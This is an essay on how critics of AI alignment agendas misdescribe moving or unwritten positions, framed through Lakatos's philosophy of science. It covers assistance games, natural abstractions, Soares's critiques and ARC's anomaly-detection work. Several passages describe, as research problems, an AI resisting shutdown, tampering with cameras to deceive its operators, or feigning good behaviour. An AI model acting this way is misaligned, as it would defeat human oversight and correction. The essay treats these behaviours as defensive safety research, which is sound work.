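# Moving targets, straw men and unfalsifiable cores in critiques of AI alignment agendas

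## What a research agenda is, and how Lakatos judged research programmes

AI alignment is research that aims to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than any that exist today. Much of this work falls under research agendas, each a connected set of problems, methods and assumptions that a person or group pursues to make AI systems safe. Other researchers sometimes argue that a whole agenda will fail or is not worth the resources it takes. The agenda's proponents often answer that the critic has attacked something that nobody proposes, or that nobody proposes any more.

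An exchange from October 2022 shows the pattern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, had argued that an AI built on the main proposal of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) would not let people switch it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded CHAI at the University of California, Berkeley. The blogger Scott Alexander set out the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and included Russell's response that MIRI's argument "simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal". Yudkowsky restated the objection, and Alexander declined to say who was right. To settle the dispute, a reader would have to establish what CHAI had proposed before judging whether MIRI's objection applied to it.

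### The parts of an agenda

CHAI's proposal rests on the assistance game, a formal model in which an AI aims to maximise a person's utility (a measure of how good each outcome is for that person) but does not know that utility and learns about it from what the person does. Other agendas are quite different. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour.

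An agenda of any of these kinds contains a problem, a method, some assumptions and a theory of impact, which is an account of how its results would make advanced AI safer. Assistance games illustrate all four. The problem is that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected machine would do less for that goal. The method is to leave the goal open and let the machine infer it from human behaviour. This assumes that behaviour carries enough information about what people want, and that engineers can get a real system to play the game. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody knows where to fit such uncertainty into the training of a modern neural network. Russell replied that this is a difficulty for deep learning in particular, and that other kinds of AI program exist. The theory of impact is that a machine unsure of its goal would treat a person reaching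 for the off switch as evidence about that goal, and would let the person press it.

An agenda-level critique argues that a whole research agenda will fail or is not worth the resources it takes. It calls for a different kind of answer than a review of a single paper does. In one well-known paper from the tradition behind assistance games, researchers built a model of helicopter flight with a few unknown parameters, inferred those parameters from a recording of a skilled pilot, and had the computer fly the helicopter. A reviewer can ask whether the inference was sound and whether the helicopter stayed in the air, but neither answer settles whether a machine far more intelligent than its makers would let them switch it off. The agenda could therefore succeed or fail whatever the quality of the paper.

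### Why theories do not fail one at a time

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty with physics. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if one can state an observation that would prove it wrong. By this standard, honest scientists name the observation in advance, and Marxists who refuse to name one are practising pseudoscience. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, objected in a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), that scientists do not behave like this and would be foolish to. He said that if Popper had asked Newtonians what would make them give up Newton's theory, some would have been as "nonplussed" as the Marxists. Lakatos proposed judging research programmes instead, each a series of theories that share a centre.

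The reason is partly a matter of logic. Newton's three laws of motion and law of gravitation do not by themselves imply anything about what an astronomer will see tonight. The astronomer must add where the planets are, how heavy they are, how the atmosphere bends light and how the telescope works. Write C for the central claims, A for these auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. When the prediction fails, the argument runs:

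- if C and A are both true, then O;
- O did not happen;
- so C and A are not both true.

The conclusion does not show which of them is false. Instruments also depend on theories. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagined a radio telescope that recorded orbits inconsistent with the best theory of gravity. An astronomer could take the result as refuting the theory of gravity or, equally, the theory of radio optics on which the telescope depends.

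Critics also face the problem that scientists seldom write down their auxiliary assumptions. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Jean Stas later measured chlorine at 35.5. This measurement contradicts Prout's claim only if Stas's chlorine was pure, and the grounds for thinking it was pure came from a separate theory about which procedures purify a gas. A critic of Prout therefore had to spell out the position, including the purity assumption, before refuting it. Lakatos described the critic's target as "shaped while the arrow is already in the air".

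When a prediction fails, researchers have to choose what to give up. Lakatos held that members of a research programme make most of that choice beforehand. They agree to keep certain central claims, the hard core, whatever happens. To protect the core, they may adjust or replace a surrounding set of auxiliary assumptions, the protective belt. He used to illustrate this in lectures with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian keeps the theory of gravitation and proposes that an unknown small planet is pulling the first one off course. When a search with a bigger telescope finds nothing, the Newtonian proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, the Newtonian suggests that the theory behind its instruments may be wrong.

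Lakatos meant this as a description of good science, though it sounds like evasion and could be read as a satire on Newtonians. Each step added a testable claim about the world, and he considered this good science at least as long as some of the tests succeeded.

A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out set of hints about what to build next. Newton started with a single planet, treated as a point, orbiting a fixed sun. His own third law ruled that model out, so he let the sun and the planet circle their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls (the mathematics of this delayed the *Principia* by more than ten years), set the balls spinning, and only then added the planets' pull on one another. He made few of these changes in response to observations that contradicted his models. He already knew that the early models were false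 and roughly what would replace them, so a critic who refuted one would have told him nothing new.

### Progress, degeneration and the protected core

Lakatos judged programmes by what their repairs produce, since shielding the core cannot separate good programmes from bad if every programme does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two conditions for his standard. Each new version of the theory must predict something that earlier versions did not, and that neither rival programmes nor common opinion would lead anyone to expect. Some of these new predictions must also come true. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive; otherwise it is degenerating. In the 1968 paper, Lakatos required new content at every step but confirmation only now and then, which allows for long stretches in which no new predictions are confirmed.

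Halley's comet was one of Lakatos's favourite examples. When Newton published, most people took comets for signs of divine anger, and Kepler had thought that they travel in straight lines. Edmond Halley, working within Newton's programme, calculated from a short stretch of one comet's path that it would return in seventy-two years. Lakatos says Halley had the time right "to the minute", but the argument requires only that the comet returned and that nobody outside the programme had any reason to expect it.

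Lakatos's contrasting case was Marxism. He said it began by boldly predicting that the working class would sink into absolute poverty, that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrially advanced society, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions and no conflicts of interest with one another. When these predictions failed, Marxists used a theory of imperialism to explain rising wages, and made other additions to explain the revolution in industrially backward Russia, the 1956 uprising in Budapest, and the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. Lakatos complained that they "cooked up" every one of these explanations after the event and that none led to a new prediction that came true. The Newtonian with the straying planet also changed the auxiliary assumptions after a failure, but that change predicted a new planet that astronomers could look for.

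Lakatos later softened the demand for novelty. Astronomers had known about a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, so under the original standard the explanation did not count in the theory's favour. His student Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should count as new if nobody had devised the programme's core to explain it, and Lakatos accepted the amendment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the change an improvement, though one that some might find suspiciously convenient.

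On this account an unfalsifiable core need not be a fault. The core is unfalsifiable partly because its holders have decided to keep it, and partly because it often predicts nothing without auxiliary assumptions. Lakatos had historical examples of scientists being right to keep a core. If the earth moves round the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over a year. Astronomers looked for this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus and did not find it until 1838, when instruments had become good enough. Prout's programme had a similar history. In 1860 Stas pronounced the idea without foundation, but fifty years later Ernest Rutherford's school found that two pure elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be separable by physical means, and ordinary chlorine turned out to be a mixture. A rule obliging scientists to drop a core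 at its first failed prediction would have ended both programmes early. The drawback of Lakatos's more lenient rule is that it is hard to tell a Proutian from a crank while their programmes are still under way.

### Feyerabend's objection and the public record

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and close friend of Lakatos, pressed that point. He argued that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so a verdict of degeneration has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. Because Lakatos never set one, Feyerabend concluded that his standards forbid nothing.

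In *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos replied that this confuses judging a programme with advising people what to work on. He held that a scientist may rationally take the risk of staying with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, "and even after", but must not "deny its poor public record" or deceive themselves about the risk. He then restricted this freedom somewhat by saying that journal editors should refuse to publish people who persist with a degenerating programme, and research foundations should refuse to fund them.

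Feyerabend saw a dilemma in the two halves of that reply. If editors and funders act on the verdicts, the method is conservative and ends programmes that might have recovered. If nobody has to act on them, a scientist may do anything at all. *Reconstructing Lakatos* (Motterlini, 2001) traces this dilemma through the two men's writings and letters. Lakatos died before finishing his full answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the problem as still open and doubts that he had an answer, since Feyerabend sent him successive drafts of the argument over the last six years of Lakatos's life and the surviving letters contain threats and jokes but no counterargument.

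A case from Lakatos's own circle suggests that Feyerabend's worry was practical. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that the programme attributing group differences in measured intelligence to environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that younger generations were scoring far above their parents and grandparents, a gap that heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Had journals and foundations followed Lakatos's advice, they would have denied that programme publication and funding before this evidence appeared.

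Feyerabend's objection weakens the advice about money more than the rule about honesty, because keeping a public record doesn't require a time limit. It does require a written statement of what the programme was expected to deliver, which alignment agendas often lack.

### Where alignment agendas differ from scientific programmes

Lakatos was writing about attempts to explain the world, whereas an alignment agenda is partly an engineering plan, which can fail without any theory being false. The method may cost too much, it may be ready only after the systems it was meant for are already in use, or the companies that build AI may decline to adopt it. Russell's argument about the off switch is mathematics about an idealised machine, and it could be entirely correct even if nobody ever finds a way to train a neural network to be such a machine. A plan can also succeed without a correct theory,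 as when people built sound bridges long before anyone had a correct theory of stresses in materials. So when a critic says that an agenda "will not work", it helps to ask whether they are disputing a claim about how AI systems behave or a forecast about a project.

The claims also concern systems that do not exist yet. Astronomers had to wait to test Halley's prediction, but they knew which part of the sky to watch. Researchers have only current models, simplified experiments and arguments, and drawing conclusions from these about much more capable AI requires an auxiliary assumption. A proponent whose method fails on today's models can therefore say that later models will be different, and a critic can say the same when the method succeeds.

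Lakatos's patience is also harder to justify here. He thought that young programmes deserve lenient treatment and may need decades to produce anything, and that rational judgement comes late. Motterlini finds him repeating Hegel's phrase for this, that the owl of Minerva flies at dusk. If very capable AI arrives before then, the verdict on an agenda may come too late to matter. The risk also falls on different people. A chemist who stuck with Prout mostly risked his own career, whereas a company that relies on a failing safety method endangers its users and perhaps everyone else. Lakatos's permission to persist seems reasonable for someone researching a doubtful agenda, but it does not justify relying on that agenda to deploy a powerful system.

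Lakatos also held that there is "no refutation without a better theory". Physicists need some theory of gravity to work with, so they keep a flawed one until they have a better one. But a safety plan can be refuted without a better plan. An engineer who shows that a proposed bridge would fall has made a complete criticism without designing another, because one option is not to build.

Some alignment agendas are almost entirely theoretical and predict no observations. For these, the closest model is Lakatos's earlier verdict on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to construct a logic for measuring how strongly evidence supports a theory. Lakatos criticised Carnap's work for drifting from its original problem, since it made no predictions that could fail. That problem led to sub-problems, which led to further sub-problems, and Carnap solved some of them, so the work looked busy and successful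 from inside. But it had begun with how facts support scientific theories and was ending in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called such a shift degenerating when people end up solving only problems they created while trying to solve the original one. A critic can apply this test to a theoretical agenda without waiting for an experiment.

The Carnap case also bears on disputes about straw men. Popper was Carnap's chief critic, and most observers thought that Carnap had won. According to the philosopher John Fox, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they thought so because Popper's supposed refutations all failed, either because they were fallacious or because they misrepresented what Carnap had said. Lakatos accepted this but still sided with Popper on whether the programme was making progress. A critic can be wrong about what an agenda claims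 and still be right that it is failing, so a proponent who proves the misreading has not answered the charge of failure.

Lakatos is a poor guide to what a programme's proponents actually claimed. He wanted historians to tell the story of a programme as it ought to have gone and to put what really happened in the footnotes. He remarked that Prout never articulated the "Proutian programme", and he would have had historians include electron spin in Niels Bohr's programme of 1913, although Bohr may not have thought of it then. Thomas Kuhn protested that no historian would knowingly put a false report into the narrative. The improved version may be the right one to judge when asking whether an idea has promise, but it cannot show whether a critic in a given year correctly described what people were then proposing.

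Informal writing about AI has nevertheless adopted Lakatos's vocabulary, with mostly weak results. One line of argument treats artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across the board) as the programme and the term's changing definition as proof of degeneration. The standard was first passing for human in conversation, then a ladder of capabilities, then the ability to do most economically valuable work, and the argument holds that each change lowered the bar to rescue the idea. The definitions did change, but different companies and researchers offered them for different purposes, and nobody has shown that they shared a hard core. A new definition is also not a failed prediction unless somebody had made a dated prediction in the old terms. Some of the changes came after systems had met the earlier standard, which is hard to count as an anomaly. Listing results already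 known as the successful "predictions" of a rival view repeats what Lakatos criticized the Marxists for doing. Applying his standard properly to an alignment agenda would have to start with a text, its date, and some agreement among the agenda's proponents that it states their views.

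## Agendas without an authoritative written statement

Many alignment agendas have no canonical statement. A researcher works out an idea over several years of blog posts, answers questions about it in comment threads, explains the newest version in a talk or a private conversation, and never writes down the rest. Few researchers mark which of their old posts they no longer believe.

When an agenda has no authoritative written statement, a critic has to write one before judging the agenda. That involves collecting the texts, working out how their claims support one another, and guessing which claims the proponents still hold. The critic can miss a post that answers the objection, or connect two claims that the proponents never meant to connect. Guessing which claims they still hold is the riskiest step, because a proponent may have dropped a claim a year ago without telling anyone.

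### Reconstructing natural abstractions

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is a well-documented case. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most minds, including AI systems, settle on roughly the same high-level summaries of the world. A person watching a gear turn, for example, keeps track of its speed and perhaps its temperature, and ignores the motion of each atom. If the hypothesis is true, an advanced AI would have concepts that people can recognise, which should make it easier to direct the AI at things people care about.

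In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda. Most of the review explains the agenda, and only the last part criticises it. Wentworth had spread the material over a large number of posts, each adding a small piece to earlier ones. He had stated most of the definitions and proofs informally, so a reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. The reviewers sort the posts for newcomers in an appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*. They suggest starting with a post that Wentworth wrote for people who had read none of the others, but warn that it leaves out his newer ways of thinking about abstraction, so a critic who read no further would have a clear but outdated account of the agenda.

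The reviewers then had to separate claims that readers had been conflating, and they identified two main claims, which they divided into nine narrower ones. The universality hypothesis is that most minds learn abstractions from the same limited, roughly discrete set, that any sufficiently general mind can learn the whole set, and that both humans and machine-learning models use abstractions from it. "Discrete" means that minds track a gear's speed and its temperature but not some arbitrary product of the two. The redundant information hypothesis is a mathematical account of what the set contains. It holds that natural abstractions depend only on information that is repeated in many places in the world. For example, one can estimate a gear's speed from any small patch of the gear, but one cannot recover a single atom's velocity from a distant patch.

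The division matters to a critic because minds might converge on the same concepts even if this mathematics describes them wrongly. Without it, people argued about different claims under the same name. In one comment thread, a reader who took the hypothesis to be about convergence found that someone else took it to be about proving things about environments, and suggested that everyone stop using the name.

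The reviewers couldn't determine from public texts what Wentworth still believed, so they met him and showed him a draft. One of his yearly plan updates had mentioned a proof that abstractions lead to a mathematically convenient family of probability distributions. He told them privately that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false. He also had less confidence in his formal definitions of redundancy than in most of his other claims, and he had an unpublished version of one theorem that removed a restrictive assumption. A critic relying only on the posts might have attacked the failed proof or credited the agenda with it, and either would have misdescribed Wentworth's position in 2023. Even after the meeting, the reviewers warned that they might have misunderstood him in places.

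### The gaps they found, and Wentworth's answers

One of the agenda's main results is the Telephone theorem. It concerns information passing along a chain, as in the children's game. Call the starting state X₀ and the later links X₁, X₂ and so on, where each link depends only on the one before it. The mutual information I(X₀; Xₜ) measures how much link t reveals about the start. The argument runs:

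- I(X₀; Xₜ) can never rise along the chain and can never fall below zero, so it approaches a limit.
- Far along the chain, link t and a later link t + k therefore reveal almost the same amount about X₀. Someone who knows the later link learns almost nothing more about the start from the earlier one.
- So P(X₀ | Xₜ) ≈ P(X₀ | Xₜ₊ₖ). The best available guess about the start stops changing, and the chain passes on whatever information has survived almost perfectly.

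Wentworth had sketched this proof, and the reviewers wrote it out in full but objected to the conclusion he drew from it. He had said it was basically proven that distant parts of the universe affect each other only through small, low-dimensional summaries. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. For example, a chain that copies its starting state perfectly at every step satisfies the theorem without compressing anything. Wentworth accepted this and said he had been "a bit overexcited at the time". Intuitions from physics had led him to treat perfectly transmitted information as necessarily compact.

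He also accepted two other objections and said that he was already working on both. The first was that the theorem describes an infinitely long chain, whereas the abstractions people use apply at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but that detail is lost from another galaxy. The second was that the theory measures how much information two minds share but ignores how they store it. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one mind stores a number and another stores the output of such a function applied to it, they hold the same information, yet the second mind could not work out the number. Sharing a concept only in this sense would not make an AI's concepts readable to people.

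Wentworth disputed the objection that his definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. The reviewers imagined two particles that are always on the same side of a line, which makes the side redundant information because either particle's position reveals it. The redundancy disappears if the pair is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way of dividing up the world, and that variables mixing far-apart regions are not a sensible choice. One reviewer was unconvinced, since centre-of-mass descriptions seem reasonable and many small local changes of variable can add up to a large non-local one, and they did not settle the question.

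In this exchange Wentworth did not complain that the reviewers had attacked a position he did not hold, so he and the reviewers could argue about variables and theorems. They still disagreed about how far along the agenda was. Wentworth had written that the core theory was "80% nailed down", but the reviewers thought that several open questions belonged to the core. In April, September and December of 2021 he had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon, but the reviewers knew of no major test by 2023. He answered that he had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks the previous summer, and that he ran experiments to learn things himself, not to build a defensible case.

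One of the reviewers later regretted the review's emphasis. The review had covered so much that its main complaint was hard to find, and the discussion in the comments had made it look as though the two sides hardly disagreed. This reviewer still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than the results warranted. By then, the reviewer also thought that people were discussing natural abstractions much less, which made the review's careful description of the agenda less valuable.

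### One critic and a dozen agendas

Few critics can spend that much effort on one agenda, and a critic of the whole field cannot do so for every agenda. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI instead wrote short dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers. Soares asked each whether their plan would survive a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. Soares concluded that at least nine approaches either assumed the problem away or hoped to avoid it, but warned that the researchers would probably not endorse the descriptions.

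Soares's imagined Wentworth said he worked mostly on a descriptive account of human values. The real Wentworth replied that this had come up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky, and that he spent most of his time on how AI systems represent abstractions. His correction is relevant to Soares's claim that nobody was currently spending much time on natural abstractions, which Soares had named as about the only approach outside MIRI's circle that might help with the core difficulty.

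The reply about truthful AI is harder to judge. Soares imagined Owen Cotton-Barratt proposing to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. The main author of the truthful AI paper's alignment appendix denied ever thinking of this as a plan for the central problems, and quoted the appendix. It says that work on truthfulness would face many of the usual difficulties, but also that truthfulness "might provide a solution outright". Soares therefore overstated a hope that the paper did express, and left out the disclaimer beside it.

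Stuart Armstrong's case is odder, because Soares quoted him and understood his aim but still picked out the wrong part of his method. Soares had been unable to work out Armstrong's views on "concept extrapolation" from his published writing, and Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman asked him to print their own words in the post. Soares printed their emails, then wrote in summary that they wanted alignment to keep pace with capabilities and were getting image classifiers to ask for labels on ambiguous data. Armstrong replied that asking for labels was a minor part of the work that he had repeatedly tried to play down, and apologised for failing to communicate "again". The emails support him, since they are mainly about making an AI revise its goals when its picture of the world changes, and requests for labels come up as a side benefit.

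Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) mostly defended the view that Soares attributed to him. ARC was working on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means training a reporter that states what an AI system knows. Soares had presented the proposal as coming from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand it. Soares objected that an AI might gain abilities by routes other than gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, and that the reporter would then lose track of what the AI was thinking. Christiano answered that ARC already considered such routes and listed four, including an AI that searches for solutions internally and one that devises better ways to think. None seemed fatal to him, and he asked for a concrete example in which the reporter would fail. He corrected one part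 of the description, saying that the reporter was not meant to be a separate AI decoding an alien mind. Another member of the project added that the project explicitly did not rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know.

Rohin Shah, whom Soares had merged with Richard Ngo into a single imaginary speaker, agreed with the main charge that his plans did not engage much with a sharp left turn. He thought one unlikely and was trying to solve the problem in the worlds he expected. Soares had therefore described the coverage of Shah's plans correctly, and their remaining disagreement was about how likely a sharp left turn was. Shah and Ngo both raised a smaller objection, that the imaginary speaker could not see why Soares was worried. They shared his worry but did not understand why he was so confident.

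A reader who reviewed the post said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases. This reader argued that a critic who quotes can reason carefully about the text even with a mistaken picture of its author. Someone else defended Soares, saying that checking every section would have been too much work and that a quick skim of the comments had found more disagreement than complaints of misrepresentation. But Wentworth, Armstrong, the person who wrote the truthfulness appendix and the member of the ARC project had all complained of misrepresentation. Quoting the truthfulness paper would have helped, because its disclaimer was in print. Armstrong complained even though the section on his work used quotation.

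Soares's broad conclusion that few people were working on the sharp left turn still mostly holds after these corrections, because Shah accepted it for his own plans and the truthfulness appendix's author denied having a solution to the central problems. His verdicts on particular agendas are much less reliable.

In his reply, Christiano also directed the complaint at Soares, whose own case had no authoritative statement. He wrote that Soares's thinking "is happening in private" and that others saw only the vague intuitions it produced. Christiano had spent years around MIRI and suspected that he understood its position better than almost anyone outside it, yet he could not reconstruct the argument for a sharp left turn in enough detail to test it.

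### Treating an institute as one author

A critic who cannot find a text that states an agenda may attribute the agenda to an organisation instead, writing that "MIRI thinks" or "CHAI proposes" something. In the 2022 dispute about assistance games, Russell himself spoke of "the CHAI proposal". Lawrence Chan, then a doctoral student at CHAI co-advised by Russell, responded to the dispute by calling it a mistake to picture CHAI as a single agent pursuing that agenda. He estimated that fewer than half of the people there worked specifically on the safety of very advanced AI, and that perhaps a quarter of those worked on assistance games, which implies less than about one person in eight at CHAI.

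Chan was not among them, partly because of the problems Yudkowsky had raised. He reported that in another student's informal survey, two-thirds sided with Yudkowsky over Russell. These are one student's rough figures and a survey of unstated size, but unless they are badly wrong, "CHAI's view" was not the view of most people at CHAI. A critic who refuted assistance games would therefore have refuted only Russell and some of his colleagues, and Russell's supporters could not claim that the institute's staff as a whole endorsed the proposal.

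People who valued assistance games also disagreed about what the games were for. Chan saw them as an explanation of why one would want an AI to accept correction, not as an algorithm that anyone should build. He borrowed Shah's description of them as "math poetry". The objection that the algorithm would fail in practice applies to proponents who want to implement it, but not to Chan's reading.

### Catalogues and official papers

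Some people have tried to supply the missing statements. The first Shallow Review, a catalogue of live research agendas in alignment and safety, appeared on 27 November 2023, and later editions followed. Its website has an entry for each agenda. The entry on Wentworth's area, *Natural abstractions*, lists four researchers, an estimated one to ten full-time equivalents, and the agenda's outputs, and has a place for critiques. These entries make collecting texts much quicker.

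The entry is less helpful for deciding what anyone believes. Its listed outputs include a paper on "natural latents" by Wentworth and David Lorell, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by four machine-learning researchers whom the entry does not name among the agenda's people. Another is a paper on levels of abstraction co-written by Leon Lang, one of the 2023 reviewers. These works share a subject, but nothing in the list indicates that their authors accept one another's claims. A critic who treated the entry as a statement of the agenda's beliefs would be assuming, without evidence from the list, that some proponent holds all of these claims.

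An official paper has an authority that an outsider's catalogue lacks. Google DeepMind's long paper on its approach to technical safety, published in April 2025, gives the laboratory's critics a dated text to quote. Chan's remarks about CHAI are a reason to read any such paper as the position only of the researchers who signed it. Their colleagues may disagree, and the signers themselves may later change their views.

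### Whether early work should be written down precisely

Wentworth deliberately left his agenda informal because he believed a researcher should add formal detail only when it is the right detail. He thought academic incentives push people to prove something airtight about an artificial version of the problem, because that is easier to defend than a sketch of the real one. He had expected all along that finite chains would replace the infinite ones in his theorems, and had written his proofs only as precisely as he thought would carry over. Newton had treated his early planetary models in much the same way.

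But Wentworth's readers did not know this. One reviewer said that the posts had not conveyed it and was sympathetic once Wentworth explained, but added that most of his writing had suggested that much of the theoretical work was finished. Wentworth conceded that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. He had also hoped that mathematicians would tidy up the proofs. Chan, Lang and Jenner were the first to fully formalise the Telephone theorem and another of his main results, about a year and a half after the results became public.

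Part of the defence rests on tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but cannot fully put into words. Wentworth said he had a good deal of evidence for a rough version of his hypothesis, but that outsiders could not necessarily read that evidence. He also thought people would have to try and fail at the underlying problems before they saw why abstraction was the obstacle. That may well be true, as experienced researchers often sense where a problem is hard before they can say why. But a mistaken intuition feels the same to the person who has it, and a critic cannot tell the two apart. If a critic's failure to see the point is taken only as proof that they have not struggled long enough, no outside criticism can count.

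The reviewers agreed that formalising the wrong thing is a waste, and asked for something more modest. Their list of nine claims contains almost no mathematics, but it shows which are nearly certain, which are bold, and which have a theorem behind them. Such a list can be written before the theory is finished. Without formalising anything prematurely, Wentworth could also have published what he told the reviewers in private, that one proof had failed and that the statement it was meant to establish was probably false.

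## Agendas that change before the critique is read

A written statement of an agenda helps a critic only while the agenda's proponents still stand by it. Researchers can change the aim, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when it gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, or they can keep the aim and change the method. The AI systems the agenda is about can also change while the researchers revise nothing, because AI companies decide what to build.

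### How quickly a critique goes out of date

Suppose, purely for illustration, that proponents revise an agenda at random moments, once every 12 months on average. The chance of at least one revision within t months is then 1 − exp(−t/12).

- If a critique takes 6 months to write, the chance that its target has changed by publication is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%.
- For someone who reads it a year after publication, 18 months have passed, and the chance is 1 − exp(−1.5), or about 78%.

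The model's most important omission is that many revisions do not change what the critique attacks. If only one revision in four does, the exponents shrink to a quarter of their size and the chances fall to about 12% and 31%. The model also leaves out the delay between a change of mind and its announcement, and the possibility that the critique itself causes the revision.

A critique's age is a poor guide to whether it still applies. It is more useful to check whether the objection depends on the part of the agenda that changed. An objection that doesn't is as strong as it was before, however much else the proponents have rewritten. When an objection does depend on that part, the reader still has to check whether the replacement has the same weakness.

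### ARC's agenda from 2021 to 2025

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its report on eliciting latent knowledge in December 2021. The report's running example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. An AI predicts what the cameras will show, and its operators want to know whether it predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault or that someone will tamper with the cameras.

By late 2022 the method had changed. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), ARC proposed starting with cases in which nobody tampers and finding out what inside the model makes it predict a diamond on camera. An algorithm would then check whether the same explanation holds in each new case, and raise an alarm if it does not. The explanations would be heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. For example, nobody has proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but mathematicians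 have a heuristic argument that there would be infinitely many such pairs if primes were scattered at random with their known density. ARC wanted a formal language for such arguments, so that a computer could find and use them without any human understanding them.

Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) that ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report. The two main uses he gave for heuristic explanations were the anomaly detection just described and low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model would do something too rare to turn up in tests.

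A commenter objected that nothing yet justified making heuristic arguments the foundation of such a large plan, and compared this to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata (simple grid-based programs). ARC replied that this was probably the best critique the agenda had received. It then described four versions of the idea, ranging from any mathematical account of explanation to one with detailed formal requirements, and conceded that it had focused too much on the most detailed version.

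In November 2025 ARC announced another change. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the narrower goal of estimating a model's average behaviour better than one can by running it on random inputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows the three conditions are required and independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, reaching 10⁻¹⁸ after about 3 million runs. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs.

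ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is more general. Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. ARC conjectures that for every network architecture, some estimator can match that error in about the same time as sampling takes. The estimator would receive the network's weights and an explanation of roughly the same length, and could not rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. It would have to succeed on average over many questions about the network, since otherwise the explanation could contain the answer. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to beat sampling easily on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

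These statements came about 11, 23 and 13 months apart, going by the dates in LessWrong's list of posts *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. Over that time, ARC changed its method and its intermediate goals but kept its final aim of aligning systems far more capable than today's.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, a mathematician, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He later wrote in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that he had been very sceptical of the agenda from the beginning, and his doubts eventually led him to leave. He began writing about ARC's plans more than a year before he published anything, but kept postponing because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to its main architects, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. In the timing model, there is a 63% chance that the agenda will change during a year of writing. He published *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*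 in three parts between 30 April and 2 May 2025, and warned that the agenda was evolving in ways he could no longer see.

Matolcsi worried most about what ARC called empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains this further. ARC's method would have to accept such facts as given. But if it also accepted as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it would miss a model that was only pretending. Matolcsi saw no way to separate the regularities the method should accept from those it should not.

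ARC hoped to avoid having to specify how deep explanations must go by giving the search for them a limited budget and rewarding it for explaining what matters most. Matolcsi called the problem of dividing that budget, known as capacity allocation, crucial and unsolved. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but has no theory connecting them. A search that is rewarded for deeper explanations might spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception.

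He also worried about explanations that appeal to goals. People expect food in the shops because competent staff have the job of putting it there. Similarly, we might explain the diamond on camera by saying that a competent AI has the goal of keeping it on camera, but that explanation fits honest guarding and tampering equally well.

In the second part, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi argued that the alarm would go off whenever an honest AI did something new. ARC proposed fixing this by deleting parts of the AI's plan and checking what the cameras would then show. A half-finished plan to tamper with the cameras might leave one showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, while a half-finished plan to guard the diamond would not. Matolcsi thought this fix had little to do with heuristic arguments, but admitted in a footnote that he might be attacking a straw man, because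 ARC may have meant deleting parts of the explanation, not the plan.

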